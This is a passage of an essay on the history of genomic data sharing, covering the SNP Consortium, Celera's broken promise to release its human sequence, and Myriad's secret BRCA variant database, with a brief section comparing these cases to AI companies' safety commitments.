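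Williamson had joined an advisory council for the NIH's genome programme, and that September he led a discussion there about how to respond. The council decided to create a public collection of variants, and Collins suggested that public bodies and companies might pay for it together.

The SNP Consortium started work in April 1999. Its ten founding companies were AstraZeneca, Bayer, Bristol-Myers Squibb, Glaxo Wellcome, Hoechst Marion Roussel, Hoffmann-La Roche, Novartis, Pfizer, Searle and SmithKline Beecham. Each pledged $3 million over two years, and the Wellcome Trust added $14 million, for a budget of $44 million, according to a briefing for the NIH (The SNP Consortium, 1999). Merck was not a founder, but it could use the consortium's map on the same terms as the companies that had paid.

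The founders had good reasons to pay for data that others would get free. Morgan (2003), giving the Wellcome Trust's side in *New Paradigms in Industry*, reports that Glaxo had estimated a first map of 150,000 variants would cost about $250 million, and each drug company would have needed its own. By joining the consortium, a company could get the map for $3 million, though its competitors would get it too. Members could not withdraw unless the project underperformed, so each could count on the others' money. Sharing the data only among themselves might have broken US antitrust law, and publishing it avoided that risk. Eisenberg adds that the founders expected regulators to trust genetic tests more readily if outside scientists could check the variants behind them.

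The consortium aimed to find 300,000 variants and map at least 150,000 of them. Morgan gives the number mapped as both 1.25 million and nearly 1.5 million, and Merges reports that the consortium posted 1.8 million. Even at the lowest figure, each mapped variant cost about $35, compared with roughly $1,700 under Glaxo's plan. Some of the credit belongs to the public Human Genome Project. The companies planned to locate about three-quarters of the original 150,000 by using computers to match them to the genome sequence the project was publishing. The consortium also hired laboratories that the project had built up, including Waterston's and the Sanger Centre.

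It used patent applications to make sure that nobody could patent the variants:

1. When a laboratory found new variants, the consortium filed provisional patent applications on them in batches. This fixed the date of discovery.
2. It kept the variants secret, even from its own members, until it had mapped them.
3. It then published the variants and converted the applications into statutory invention registrations. With such a registration, the applicant gives up the right to a patent, but the filing still counts as prior art from its original date.

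The consortium feared that publishing a variant before mapping it might make the variant easier for a competitor to patent. Secrecy also kept competitors from knowing which variants they could still claim. The consortium therefore released variants about three months after discovering them. Eisenberg points out that researchers who could not wait had to turn to private collections. The Bermuda Principles gave priority to getting data to scientists quickly, even when that helped a rival.

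### Why the companies paid, and where they stopped

Merges calls projects like these "property-preempting investments". A company that profits from using a resource may pay to make it public so that a rival can't own it and charge for access. This works for information because nobody can make it private again after publication. By publishing a sequence, Merck could prevent later patent claims on it without Incyte's agreement.

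Merges quotes the legal scholar Richard Epstein on why Merck accepted that others would benefit for free. In Epstein's view, a company gained much less from using the tags than it could lose if a rival held the patents. But he also saw that the arrangement was fragile. Companies that preferred open data kept their own patent applications going in case a competitor's succeeded, and if one company won the power to block others, all of them would want it. So their interest in openness depended partly on how the patent office ruled.

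The drug companies supported open data when it suited them, but they also kept paying for private data that could give them an advantage. Pfizer, Hoffmann-La Roche, Hoechst and Zeneca had all subscribed to Incyte before they or their successor companies helped found the SNP Consortium. Pfizer's deal with Incyte was worth at least six times its contribution to the public map. SmithKline had paid the most for exclusive access.

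The drug companies also did not promise to share what they discovered with the free data. Williamson argued that open tags "should stimulate patentable inventions" once scientists worked out what the genes did. Morgan, who worked for a charity, thought it entirely proper to patent proteins and treatments derived from the genome. A company could use a variant from the free map to develop a drug and keep that work private without breaking any promise to the consortium. Sturdy concludes that the large drug companies were defending their position against biotechnology firms, and their behaviour fits that reading. They needed little policing because openness served their business, but openness served it only for data they saw as raw material.

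### Whether AI companies' customers and suppliers would pay

The closest counterpart to Merck in AI would be a company that builds products on models it does not make, such as a bank or a software firm. It can lose money and customers if a model leaks confidential data or behaves unpredictably. It is expensive for each company to test every model itself, so these companies might gain by jointly paying for safety tests and publishing the results. Companies that sell chips or computing power have a weaker interest in restraint. They might welcome measures that reassure customers but would lose sales if safety rules slowed the training of new models.

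Publishing could help Merck prevent a competitor from owning the data. In AI safety, however, the problem is that a developer may skip a precaution to save time or money, and publishing a good test does not make anyone run it or delay a model that fails it. Self-interested companies might therefore pay for shared safety tools and research while doing nothing to make a developer keep a promise that delays its work or costs it money.

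Suppliers' actions so far fit this pattern. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, and joined philanthropists in putting more than $10 million into a fund for outside research. As in the SNP Consortium, competitors jointly paid for work that others could use. But the research was on the companies' own products, and contributing to the fund did not commit them to holding back a model. The argument about customers still rests mainly on the comparison with Merck. Customers can also write safety terms into their own contracts, which may protect them without producing anything that other customers can use.

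## Celera against the public project, 1998 to 2005

The drug companies in the SNP Consortium kept their promise of open data because openness suited their business. In May 1998 Celera also promised to publish its human sequence, although it planned to make its money by selling access to the same data. Celera did not keep that promise. No funder required it to, so the promise resembles an AI company's safety pledge more closely than the Bermuda Principles do. The public project's scientists had to keep publishing their data every day, knowing that Celera could use all of it.

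### The promise and the congressional hearing

On 8 May 1998 Venter met Collins and the NIH's director, Harold Varmus, at Dulles Airport near Washington to tell them about his new company. His backer, Perkin-Elmer, was putting in at least $300 million. Its subsidiary ABI made the sequencing machines used in almost every genome laboratory, and the new company would have 230 of ABI's newest machines.

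According to Sulston's *The Common Thread* (2002), the company promised in its press release to make the data public every three months. The release also included Venter's view that the information had "significant commercial value". The company said it would seek patents on only 200 to 300 genes. Sulston was Celera's most outspoken opponent, so his memoir is more reliable on dates and figures than on Venter's motives.

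A few days later Venter presented the plan to the heads of the public centres at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory near New York, and suggested that they leave the human genome to him and sequence the mouse instead. They doubted his science, and his business plan even more. A company that gave its data away every quarter would have little to sell, and Incyte and Human Genome Sciences were already claiming far more than 300 genes. Sulston thought Venter could easily backtrack to satisfy shareholders. But Venter had some credibility on this, because his nonprofit had given up $38 million the year before when it broke with Human Genome Sciences.

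On 17 June a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on how the new company would affect the federal programme. Venter testified that public availability of the sequence was "an essential feature" of the business plan. Collins replied that the public centres released their data daily, and warned that the company's commitment "might diminish over time, if business pressures came to the forefront". Maynard Olson had opposed daily release but was equally critical of Venter. He complained that all anyone had so far was a press release, according to Seachrist's report on the hearing for the trade publication *BioWorld*.

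Celera never made the quarterly data releases it had promised. In December 1998 Venter told the NIH's advisers that the plan had not changed and Celera would announce any change. By January 2000 the company was saying it would release the data with conditions, including a ban on redistributing it. Sulston writes that Celera quietly dropped the original promise as the public project sped up. Until February 2001 only paying subscribers could see Celera's human sequence.

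The public project may have helped cause the breach. Faster publication by its centres made Celera's own data less valuable and gave the company more reason to hold back whatever the public databases still lacked. In March 1999, about a week after the public project announced a faster timetable, Celera was saying that it no longer mattered who finished first. According to BioCentury's *Celera declares the sequencing race irrelevant* (1999), the company said its investment would pay for the computing power customers needed to make sense of everyone's data.

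Anyone could see that Celera had missed a quarterly release, but the people with power over the company were its shareholders and customers, who had little reason to object. A drug company paying millions of dollars a year for the database would not have wanted its competitors to get the contents free three months later.

### The fruit fly data, which Celera did release

Celera kept a similar promise about the fruit fly. Venter wanted to test his method on a smaller genome first, and he offered to work with Gerald Rubin, who was already sequencing the fly at Berkeley with NIH money. Rubin agreed on condition that all the data went into GenBank. Celera then committed to this in a signed memorandum with the University of California.

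The agreement needed some enforcing when a notice appeared on a US government website forbidding anyone to redistribute the fly data. Michael Ashburner, a fly geneticist at Cambridge, raised the alarm, and Rubin insisted that Celera keep to the agreement. Sulston recalls that the notice came down in less than two days. Celera released the sequence in March 2000. Patrinos, of the Department of Energy, said that Rubin had convinced the public side that Venter was "someone to trust" (TIME's *The Race Is Over* (2000)).

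Celera's promise about the fly data was in writing, and Rubin could check whether the company kept it and had the standing to complain if it didn't. Its promise about the human data was not in writing, and no one was in a similar position to enforce it. But the more important difference was probably that fly data were worth much less to drug companies. When the public project later offered Celera written terms for sharing human data, the company turned them down.

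### More money and a faster draft

The Wellcome Trust was the first funder to respond. Sulston was already due to meet its governors on 13 May 1998 to ask for enough money to sequence a third of the human genome instead of a sixth. Michael Morgan of the trust feared they would see no reason to pay for something a company was about to do. Sulston told them that Celera made the money more necessary, because without a strong international partner the whole genome might come under commercial control. The governors doubled the funding that day. Two days later Morgan announced the decision at Cold Spring Harbor and said the trust was prepared to challenge patents on basic genomic information in court.

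The American centres were less secure because they depended on funding from Congress, where Venter's supporters could ask why taxpayers should fund a job that a company was offering to do. People in the public project also disagreed about how to respond. Eric Lander wanted to produce rough sequence as fast as possible and correct it later. Several of Sulston's and Waterston's own staff wanted to keep finishing each stretch before starting the next, because they feared that a rough draft would make people less determined to complete the sequence.

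By the autumn of 1998, the public project's leaders had agreed to produce a draft by 2001 and a finished sequence by 2003. In February 1999 they moved the draft deadline forward again, to the spring of 2000. Sulston supported the change partly because it would block patents on the raw sequence sooner.

The new timetable favoured the largest laboratories. In March 1999 the NIH divided $81.6 million among three centres, and five others from its pilot programme had to wait for a later round. Centres abroad had no warning. André Rosenthal in Germany, who had fought his own government over daily release, told *Science* that the announcement gave the impression that groups like his were not needed.

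Perkin-Elmer profited from both sides. Its new machines cost $300,000 each, and Lander ordered 125. Tony White, Perkin-Elmer's chief executive, later said that launching Celera had "set off an arms race" in which everyone had to buy his company's equipment.

Celera's arrival changed the order in which the public centres worked and how they divided the money, but it did not lead them to hold back data.

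### Two proposals to bend the daily-release rule

The first proposal came from the Department of Energy, where Patrinos drafted an agreement in late 1998 to supply Celera with mapped DNA fragments in return for its collaboration on the three human chromosomes that the department's institute was sequencing. The terms broke the Bermuda Principles. Collins found out and told the other leaders a couple of weeks before the heads of the five largest centres met in December. Lander denounced the draft at the meeting, and the department's group withdrew from the talks. The NIH had no grant it could cut to force the withdrawal. The department's scientists gave way because colleagues they needed to work with disapproved.

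The second proposal came from people strongly committed to openness. By late 1999 it was clear that Celera would combine the public data with its own and sell the result. Tim Hubbard, who led sequence analysis at the Sanger Centre, suggested releasing the public sequence under a licence like those used for free software. Anyone would have been able to use the sequence, build products from it or pass it on, but not to add new restrictions. This would have prevented Celera from selling a database that included public sequence while forbidding customers to share it. The Wellcome Trust's head of legal matters drafted a licence.

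The staff of the public databases objected that users had always been free to do as they liked with the data, and that Incyte had been selling databases containing public sequence for years without protest. They also argued that scientists abroad who had fought their governments over the Bermuda Principles would feel betrayed. The centres dropped the idea. Sulston had been drawn to it but later accepted that the critics were right, because unrestricted access was the project's "biggest selling point".

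The licence would have moved the public project towards a conditional commitment, a promise that applies only if rivals do the same. The centres rejected it, which let Celera keep an advantage that infuriated them. They were able to do this because they had no sales to lose. Their main risk was that Congress might decide Celera had made them unnecessary, and free access was one of their best arguments against that.

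### The failed talks and the fall in biotechnology shares

Lander had been discussing a collaboration with Celera for some months, partly because he thought the press would otherwise declare the company the winner. He drafted principles under which the two sides would merge their data, publish together, and make the complete sequence free to everyone. Representatives of both sides met on 29 December 1999.

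White did most of the bargaining for Celera. He wanted the public centres to stop producing and releasing sequence once the combined data were good enough for a draft. He also wanted Celera to control the merged database, with no other company allowed to use it commercially for three to five years. Collins would consider a restriction of six months to a year at most. The public side was therefore willing to accept some delay on commercial use in return for Celera's data, but not to stop daily release.

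Paul Gilman, a Celera executive who was at the meeting, blamed the public project. He said Celera had offered to put its data in GenBank if users agreed not to compete with the company, and the public side had replied that its international agreements did not allow such a limit. His account is consistent with Sulston's, since Celera would share with anyone except competitors and the Bermuda Principles made no exception for them.

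In February 2000 the public project's negotiators wrote to Venter listing the points of disagreement, and gave him until 6 March to reply. The Wellcome Trust leaked the letter to the press a day before the deadline. It had waited until Celera finished selling new shares, which raised almost $1 billion, so that nobody could accuse it of sabotaging the sale. Sulston expected people to side with the public project once they read Celera's demands. Instead Venter and White called the leak "slimy", and Collins had to spend his interviews denying that the NIH was involved.

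About a week later Clinton and Blair issued a joint statement that raw human sequence should be freely available to all researchers. The trust had lobbied for it for more than a year. The statement had no legal force and explicitly supported patents on inventions. But CBS radio reported that the two leaders had agreed to ban patents on individual genes, and investors sold shares. By Sulston's account, ten biotechnology companies lost $30 billion in value in a day. TIME reported that Celera's shares fell from $189 to $149.25, a drop of 21 percent. Officials called a briefing to explain that the statement was "not about patents", according to a transcript from International Information Programs, a US government information service.

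The fall is a poor measure of how much open data threatened Celera, because investors were reacting to a ban that neither leader had proposed, and the Nasdaq had reached the peak of the dot-com boom only days earlier. The statement put two heads of government on record in support of the public project's main principle at a time when the project feared for its funding, but it didn't oblige Celera to release anything.

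### The tie of June 2000

The White House wanted the quarrel to end. Clinton sent his science adviser a note that read "Fix it…make these guys work together." On 7 May Patrinos had Collins and Venter to his house for pizza and beer, and over several meetings they agreed on a truce. TIME reported these terms:

- The two sides would announce their drafts together.
- They would try to publish at the same time, in separate papers.
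- Both accepted that patents were appropriate only once someone understood what a gene did.
- Each would try not to criticise the other in public.

None of these terms required Celera to release its data. The promise not to criticise probably hurt the public side more, because complaining was its main way of influencing Celera. Collins was already under pressure to keep quiet. In April he had told a conference not to believe anyone who claimed to have finished the genome within the next two years. Celera's shares fell, and his department issued a partial retraction saying he had not criticised the company. Sulston, whose funder was a British charity, could speak freely.

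The joint announcement took place on 26 June, when both Clinton and Blair happened to be free. Neither side was really ready. Sulston wrote that the public scientists had packaged what they had and called it done, and that "we were just a bunch of phonies". TIME judged Celera well ahead because the public project had decoded 97 percent of the letters but knew the order of only 53 percent. But outsiders could inspect only the public project's data at that point.

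### *Science* makes an exception

Publication gave the scientific community its best chance to make Celera share. Like many journals, *Science* normally required authors to put their sequences in a public database such as GenBank, as Moore explained in *The Scientist*. For Celera the journal agreed to let the company keep the sequence on its own website, on these terms:

- Academics could download up to a million letters a week if they agreed not to redistribute them.
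- Academics who wanted more needed a senior member of their institution to sign a guarantee that nobody would redistribute the data.
- Companies had to pay for commercial use and could not pass the data on either.

At a million letters a week, Celera's sequence of 2.91 billion letters would have taken about 56 years to download. The ban on redistribution was probably the greater obstacle, since even an academic with the signed guarantee could not add Celera's sequence to a free database. Sulston worried that other companies would demand the same terms and biologists would then have to search several separate private collections. He also thought public sequencing centres risked a lawsuit just by looking at the data.

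Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, argued that Celera's website counted as a public database and that the journal had to recognise a company's right to protect its investment. He pointed to earlier papers in which companies had not revealed all their data. Sulston answered that in a genome paper the sequence is the finding itself, so withholding it leaves readers very little to check or build on.

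Ashburner refused to review for *Science* or submit papers to it, and urged its board of reviewing editors to resign. The public project had also planned to publish in *Science*, and the Sanger Centre wanted to withdraw at once. The project's American leaders, wary of appearing to criticise a US company, waited to see the exact terms. In December 2000 the project sent its paper to *Nature* instead.

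*Science* still published Celera's paper in February 2001. Journals can usually require data deposit because most authors need a publication more than the journal needs any one paper. But the editors of *Science* badly wanted this paper, and Celera's income did not depend on academic credit.

A year later Kennedy told Russo, in *Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd*, that the arrangement was "an aberration", but he would not rule out another. In April 2002 *Science* made another such arrangement, for a draft of the rice genome by the agricultural company Syngenta, which kept the data on its own site. Kennedy cited the importance of rice as a food crop. The same issue carried a draft of a different rice subspecies by a group based in China that had deposited its sequence in the public databases, so a rice genome could be published without special terms.

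The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had meanwhile set up a committee on the question. Its report, *Sharing Publication-Related Data and Materials* (2003), held that anyone who publishes a scientific claim, whether at a company or a university, must make the data central to it freely available. A company can keep its data private, but should not then expect the credit of a scientific publication. The committee could only recommend this, so editors still had to decide whether to turn down a famous paper.

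### What Celera's terms cost other researchers

The economist Heidi Williams estimated how much Celera's restrictions slowed later research. Between 2001 and 2003, some genes were available only from Celera, under its contract, while others were free. Of the 27,882 human genes Williams identified, Celera had held 1,682, or 6 percent, for up to two years. In a paper published in final form in 2013, she compared Celera's genes with 2,851 others that became available in 2001.

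| Outcome | Celera's genes | Other genes from 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Publications per gene, 2001 to 2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40.1% | 56.3% |
| A well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

Williams used these gaps to estimate the number of missing papers. The unrounded averages are 1.239 publications for Celera's genes and 2.116 for the others, a difference of 0.877. Multiplying that by 1,682 genes gives about 1,475 papers, which she reports as around 1,400. The same method gives about 40 missing diagnostic tests.

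That calculation wrongly assumes that the two groups of genes were equally promising to begin with. Public laboratories had pursued genes of known medical importance, such as the one for Huntington's disease, before Celera could reach them. The genes left for Celera were less interesting on average, so scientists would have written fewer papers about them anyway. When Williams allowed for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001, the gap shrank from 0.88 publications to 0.33. That puts the number of missing papers closer to 550.

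Williams then ran two tests that avoid comparing Celera's genes with better ones, one of which followed each gene over time. Publications on a Celera gene rose in the first year it was free and stayed at the higher level. While Celera held a gene, scientists published about 0.11 fewer papers on it per year, a reduction of 45 percent relative to the average gene. If they had been saving up papers until the restrictions ended, publications should have surged and then declined, but she found no such surge.

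The other test covered only Celera's genes. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and past publications did not predict which genes stayed restricted for the extra year. The two groups soon had similar numbers of papers per year. But through 2009, the genes freed in 2003 remained less likely to have a known link to a trait or disease, although the difference was not statistically significant in every year. These results are consistent with scientists losing a year of research to the extra year of restriction and never making it up.

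Williams puts the overall reduction in research and product development at 20 to 30 percent, but her separate estimates vary more widely. When she controls for earlier research, the shortfall in publications is 12 to 15 percent of the average, compared with 45 percent when she follows genes over time. The evidence that Celera's terms reduced research on its genes seems strong, but the size of the effect is less certain.

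The terms affected even academics, who could use the data free for non-commercial work. Williams spoke to one scientist who did not know whether the contract allowed her to share data with her own graduate students. Many university biologists also hoped to develop products from their research, which would require a licence. Companies generally negotiated licences after they had spent money on development, when they were in a weak position to bargain. They also had to describe their ideas to Celera, which was developing its own products.

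Scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on others instead, which would make the total loss to research smaller. Williams did not try to judge whether the world would have been better off without Celera. If the company made everyone sequence faster, research on all human genes started sooner. Celera's terms covered 6 percent of the genes for at most two years, so even a modest gain in time on the other 94 percent could have outweighed the damage. She suggests that a public body might have secured both faster sequencing and open access by paying Celera a lump sum to release its data.

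Her results do not extend to gene patents, as she later found with the economist Bhaven Sampat. Their study, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), compared genes in successful US patent applications with genes in applications that failed. It also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, so luck partly determines whether an applicant gets a patent. Neither method showed that patents had an important average effect on later research or products.

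This may be because scientists can read a published patent application without signing anything, whereas Celera's users had to accept a contract first. A few patents may also have done a great deal of harm without changing the average much.

### Patents, public data and speed

In practice Celera restricted access to its genes through contracts rather than patents, although it filed far more patent applications than it had said it would. In October 1999 it announced provisional applications on 6,500 genes, while maintaining that it would pursue only 200 to 300. Williams reports that the patent office did not grant most of its applications. On the day of the tie, Venter said on British television that the company might license patents in the "small double digit figures". Sulston credited the public project's data with the change, which fits the popular story that the project stopped Celera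 from patenting the human genome, but the patent office was also raising its standards at the time.

Celera also did not sequence the genome alone. It had planned to read every part of the genome about ten times, but stopped at about five and added the public project's data. Waterston, Lander and Sulston argued in a 2002 paper that both versions Celera published relied heavily on public sequence and maps. Venter and his colleagues replied that the public data had played little part in assembling the genome. Phil Green, who had written the public centres' assembly software but stayed outside the project, sided with Waterston's group. Celera was entitled to use the data, and its use of them is a good measure of how much competitive advantage the public project gave up by releasing its data daily.

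Sulston thinks Celera made little or no difference to when the public project finished. The Wellcome Trust had funded the Sanger Centre in 1996 to complete a sixth of the genome by 2002, and the centre was on schedule before Celera appeared. He assumes rivalry would have kept the big American centres moving at a similar pace. Most other accounts give Celera more credit. *TIME* described the public project as "lumbering" and in need of an overhaul, and *Craig Venter Reflections* (2026), a retrospective by a scientist who worked in the industry at the time, recalls that Celera's announcement all but silenced those who wanted to wait for better technology.

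The public project moved its official finishing date from 2005 to 2003 within months of Celera's announcement. Sulston's evidence covers only one centre, and even he accepts that the 2000 draft was a response to the company. Celera probably brought the draft forward considerably, and the finished sequence less so.

The case that Celera made the Bermuda Principles better known is weaker. Maxson Jones and colleagues note that the public project extended the principles in 1998 to the animals and microbes it was sequencing. That may have happened without Celera, but the rivalry did give the public scientists a reason to advertise the principles. When the two papers came out in 2001, Waterston told reporters that anyone with an internet connection could use the public sequence, with no licences or documents to sign. Yet Sulston complained that most journalists ignored the issue or treated free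 release as one of two equally good choices. Celera's arrival may have strengthened the scientists' own attachment to the principles more than it raised public awareness of them.

### How the subscription business ended

Celera's customers knew they were paying for a head start. Williams quotes Venter on why Amgen, Novartis and Pharmacia Upjohn had subscribed although the data would be public in two years: "They didn't want to wait for it." Universities paid between $7,500 and $15,000 for each laboratory with access.

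The public project determined how long that head start lasted, and it could do so only because its funders kept paying after the tie. At the April 2000 conference where Collins spoke out, someone in the audience had asked why the public effort was continuing if Celera had finished. Celera stopped sequencing the human genome after its 2001 draft. If the public centres had stopped too, Celera's 1,682 genes would have stayed under contract until somebody else paid to resequence them.

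Celera tried to repeat the strategy with the mouse. In July 2001 it announced a draft that covered the genome five times, while a public consortium had reached three times. Some laboratories paid for access to Celera's draft. Venter called for an end to public funding of mouse sequencing, as he had with the human genome, but the funding again continued. Celera's advantage again shrank each month as the public version became more complete.

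By 2002 the company had turned to developing drugs, and Venter had left. Sulston noted that it had once promised to be the "definitive source" of genomic information and now called itself a "leading provider". Its most valuable discovery was the compound that became the cancer drug ibrutinib. According to *Craig Venter Reflections*, the work on it owed little or nothing to the genome database, and other owners made the fortune from the drug.

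In 2005, seven years after promising to release its data every three months, Celera ended subscriptions to its database and gave its human, mouse and rat sequence to GenBank. The finished public version of the human genome had been free for two years by then, so the company had little left to protect.

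## Myriad Genetics and the breast cancer gene data

Myriad Genetics, a testing company in Salt Lake City, sent variants it found in two breast cancer genes to a public database until late 2004. In 2005, the year Celera gave its human sequence to GenBank, Myriad adopted a policy of keeping its data on those genes secret. Unlike Celera, which broke a promise it had made before it had any data to sell, Myriad dropped a practice it had followed for years. The change also affected patients more directly, because other laboratories needed Myriad's records to tell people what their test results meant.

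### Why one laboratory cannot interpret a rare variant

Everyone has the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2, which help protect cells against cancer. Some people inherit a variant that stops one of these genes from working. A woman with such a variant has a 40 to 80 percent chance of developing breast cancer in her lifetime and an 11 to 40 percent chance of ovarian cancer, according to *Consistency of BRCA1 and BRCA2 Variant Classifications Among Clinical Diagnostic Laboratories*. About one in 250 people of European descent carries such a variant. Women who learn that they carry one may choose closer monitoring, or surgery to remove healthy breasts or ovaries.

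Laboratories have found tens of thousands of variants in BRCA1 and BRCA2, and most are harmless. Some clearly stop the protein from working. Others change a single amino acid, and the sequence alone rarely shows whether the change matters. When a laboratory can't tell, it reports a "variant of uncertain significance", which gives the patient very little to act on.

Suppose five laboratories each see the same rare variant once, in a woman with breast cancer whose mother also had the disease. Breast cancer is common, so one such family could be a coincidence. Suppose also that a variant of this type has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, and that this family history is three times as likely if the variant is harmful as if it is harmless. One family then raises a laboratory's estimate from 10 to 25 percent, which leaves the variant uncertain. If the laboratories pool their five families,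 the factor of three applies five times and the estimate rises to 96 percent. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the families are unrelated, but it shows how pooling data can help classify a variant that each laboratory alone would have to leave uncertain.

But the laboratories would have to share the family histories. If each published only "uncertain", anyone searching the database would find five uncertain results.

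Real records were about as scattered as in this example. Cook-Deegan and colleagues compared five databases in Europe and North America and found that most rare BRCA variants appeared in only one of them. None of the five had Myriad's full collection.

### How Myriad got the largest collection

A team associated with Myriad identified BRCA1 in 1994. The following year, the company filed for a patent on BRCA2 a day before a British team published its own version. Sequence released by Sulston's centre had helped the British team. Myriad then sent warning letters to other American laboratories that offered the test, and sued one at the University of Pennsylvania. From 1998 to 2013, Myriad had almost all of the US market for commercial BRCA testing. The strategy failed abroad, where Ontario's government refused to recognise the patents and Britain's National Health Service largely ignored them.

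Because nearly every American sample went to Myriad, the company received nearly every new American variant. It tested 1.45 million people for hereditary cancer between 2006 and 2016, according to The Cancer Letter's *Myriad’s Variant Reclassification Study published in JAMA* (2018). As it learned more about what the variants did, it sent 59,955 amended reports, or about one for every 24 people tested. It also offered free tests to relatives of patients with uncertain variants, which not every laboratory did.

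Myriad told the US patent office that only 3 percent of its tests gave an uncertain result, compared with 20 percent at most European laboratories. That was the company's own claim, and it took the European figure from a market research report. But Cook-Deegan, Conley and colleagues (2013) accept in *The next controversy in genetic testing* that Myriad was better at interpreting variants, and they think its private database was probably the main reason.

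### Why the deposits stopped

Myriad made its last major deposit in the Breast Cancer Information Core, the public database that the National Human Genome Research Institute maintained, in November 2004. Company officials told Robert Cook-Deegan, then a policy researcher at Duke University, that the deposits stopped initially because of trouble matching data formats, and that after 2005 the company deliberately kept the data as a trade secret.

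A few academic collaborators had access to the database until 2006. Clinicians who used Myriad's online system had to agree not to share its data without permission. The company continued to publish papers, but these revealed little. In one study of 1,433 uncertain variants, researchers with access to the database worked out what 118 of them did and published those sequences, but did not list the rest.

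Susan Manley, a Myriad executive who had joined before the test went on sale, said around 2023 on the podcast Demystifying Genetics that the public database was slow to update and sometimes introduced errors, while Myriad's own classifications changed daily. The company worried that out-of-date entries under its name would make it look bad. Myriad's chief medical officer, Rick Wenstrup, had earlier said in The Forward's *Genetics Lab Refuses to Share Data* that anyone could contribute to the public database, whatever their expertise, and that laboratories put patients at risk by relying on it.

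Myriad also wanted a return on its investment. When it sued a competitor, Ambry Genetics, it told the court that it had built the database partly with a $100 million investment and that the data made its tests more accurate, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. Medtech Insight's *Myriad Wields Proprietary Database To Protect Testing Market* reported that Myriad's president, Mark Capone, openly planned to use the database against cheaper competitors once the patents expired or a court overturned them.

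The complaint about the quality of public databases had some merit. GenomeWeb's *Genomic Variant Data Sharing Gains Support* (2016) reported that other laboratories also considered these databases unready for clinical use. Myriad later published a comparison with ClinVar, a newer public database, in which 26.7 percent of classifications differed (BioWorld's *Myriad study shows discrepancies in Clinvar database for hereditary cancer classification*). But the disagreement does not show which side was wrong, and outsiders could not check Myriad's classifications without its evidence. Myriad had reason not to rely on poor public data, but this was a much weaker reason to withhold its own.

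Privacy explains even less. Manley did not mention it, and ClinVar lists variants and their classifications without the records of individual patients.

Myriad had no serious American competitor in 2004, so competition did not force it to stop sharing data. But its patents would eventually expire, and a private database could protect its business after that. Nobody could object effectively. Myriad did not depend on a grant that a funder could withdraw, and American doctors who disliked the policy had almost nowhere else to send samples.

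### What the Supreme Court decided

The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously on 13 June 2013 that nobody can patent a DNA sequence that occurs in nature, even after isolating it from the body. *Sorry you asked?* (Cook-Deegan, Geary and colleagues, 2024) reports that the justices announced the decision just after 10:30 a.m. and that two companies were offering BRCA tests by noon. Myriad sued several competitors over patent claims it said the ruling had not covered, but the last of those cases was over by February 2015.

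The ruling ended Myriad's power to stop others from testing the genes, but it did not require the company to hand over what it had learned by testing them. The patents had covered DNA molecules and methods, while the records of which variants turned up in which families were a trade secret, information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. The law protects a trade secret against theft but lets anyone work out the same thing independently. In *Our Shared Code*, Cook-Deegan pointed out that databases and trade secrets "don't expire like patents do".

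A new competitor could therefore read a patient's BRCA genes but might not know what a rare variant meant. It could send the sample to Myriad, report an uncertain result, or help build a public collection big enough to replace Myriad's.

### Competitors build a substitute

Many new entrants to the BRCA market, including Ambry, Invitae and GeneDx, contributed their results to ClinVar, a free database of variants in all human genes. NCBI, the centre that runs GenBank, had launched it in April 2013. A laboratory submits a variant with its classification, and anyone can see where laboratories disagree. Researchers could soon compare competing laboratories' classifications of more than 2,000 BRCA variants, representing about 22,000 patients.

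In their 2024 paper, Cook-Deegan and colleagues argue that Myriad's secrecy gave its competitors a reason to cooperate. No new laboratory could catch up alone, so each gained more from the shared data than it lost by contributing its own. They competed on price, speed and the range of genes they tested. Merck had made a similar calculation about gene fragments in 1994, when it was also behind.

An international group of researchers set up a second resource, BRCA Exchange, which combines ClinVar's records on the two genes with those of other databases. It listed 11,923 variants in October 2016, fewer than Myriad had, and 72,467 by March 2024. Not all the listed variants had a reliable interpretation. When *BRCA Challenge* described the project in 2018, the project's expert panel had assessed 6,154 variants. ClinVar also accepts entries with minimal evidence, and these would have been little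 help to the five laboratories in the example.

Some companies shared data on narrower terms. Quest Diagnostics and LabCorp, the two largest American diagnostic firms, supported BRCA Share, a database that was free to academics but charged companies a subscription. *Payer reimbursement practices and incentives for improving interpretation of germline genetic testing* reports a later count of 33 companies that sold multi-gene tests for hereditary breast, ovarian or bowel cancer. Of these, 27 percent shared nothing with ClinVar and another 51 percent left out at least one gene on their panels, so only about a fifth shared variants from every gene they tested. Laboratories blamed a lack of staff and time, so some of these gaps probably have more to do with limited resources than with secrecy.

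### Patients and clinicians submit their own reports

Every Myriad test produced a report, so its customers held small pieces of its database. Two linked projects tried to collect these reports. Clinicians submitted BRCA reports to ClinVar through the Sharing Clinical Reports Project, after removing patients' names. *Challenges of web-based personal genomic data sharing* describes how patients uploaded their own reports through Free the Data and chose which kinds of users could see them.

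Neither project needed Myriad's consent. Both could recover the company's classification of a variant, which was useful to a laboratory that had never seen that variant. But the reports did not include the evidence from other families that Myriad had used, so outsiders had to trust the classification. The projects also depended on volunteers, who had to collect a database of more than a million tests one report at a time.

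In 2016 a group of patients complained to the US government that Myriad had not given them their full test data, and the company then released it voluntarily. Scientific American's *Myriad Genetics Embroiled in Breast-Cancer Data Fight—Again* reported that the patients continued with their complaint, partly because they wanted a precedent that companies must provide full results by law. The complaint quickly got them their own data, while years of requests from researchers had not persuaded Myriad to release the whole database. But a ruling in their favour would only have helped patients who asked for their data, and each would have had to decide whether to publish it.

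### Professional societies and insurers

The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics condemned the hoarding of genetic data. It singled out Myriad after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had downgraded a BRCA variant from harmful to uncertain. "No company should put their interest above best patient care," the college said, according to *Medical society asks DNA testing companies to share findings in public database* (Becker's Hospital Review). The Association for Molecular Pathology (2021), which had led the court case against Myriad's patents, also argued for broad access to variant data.

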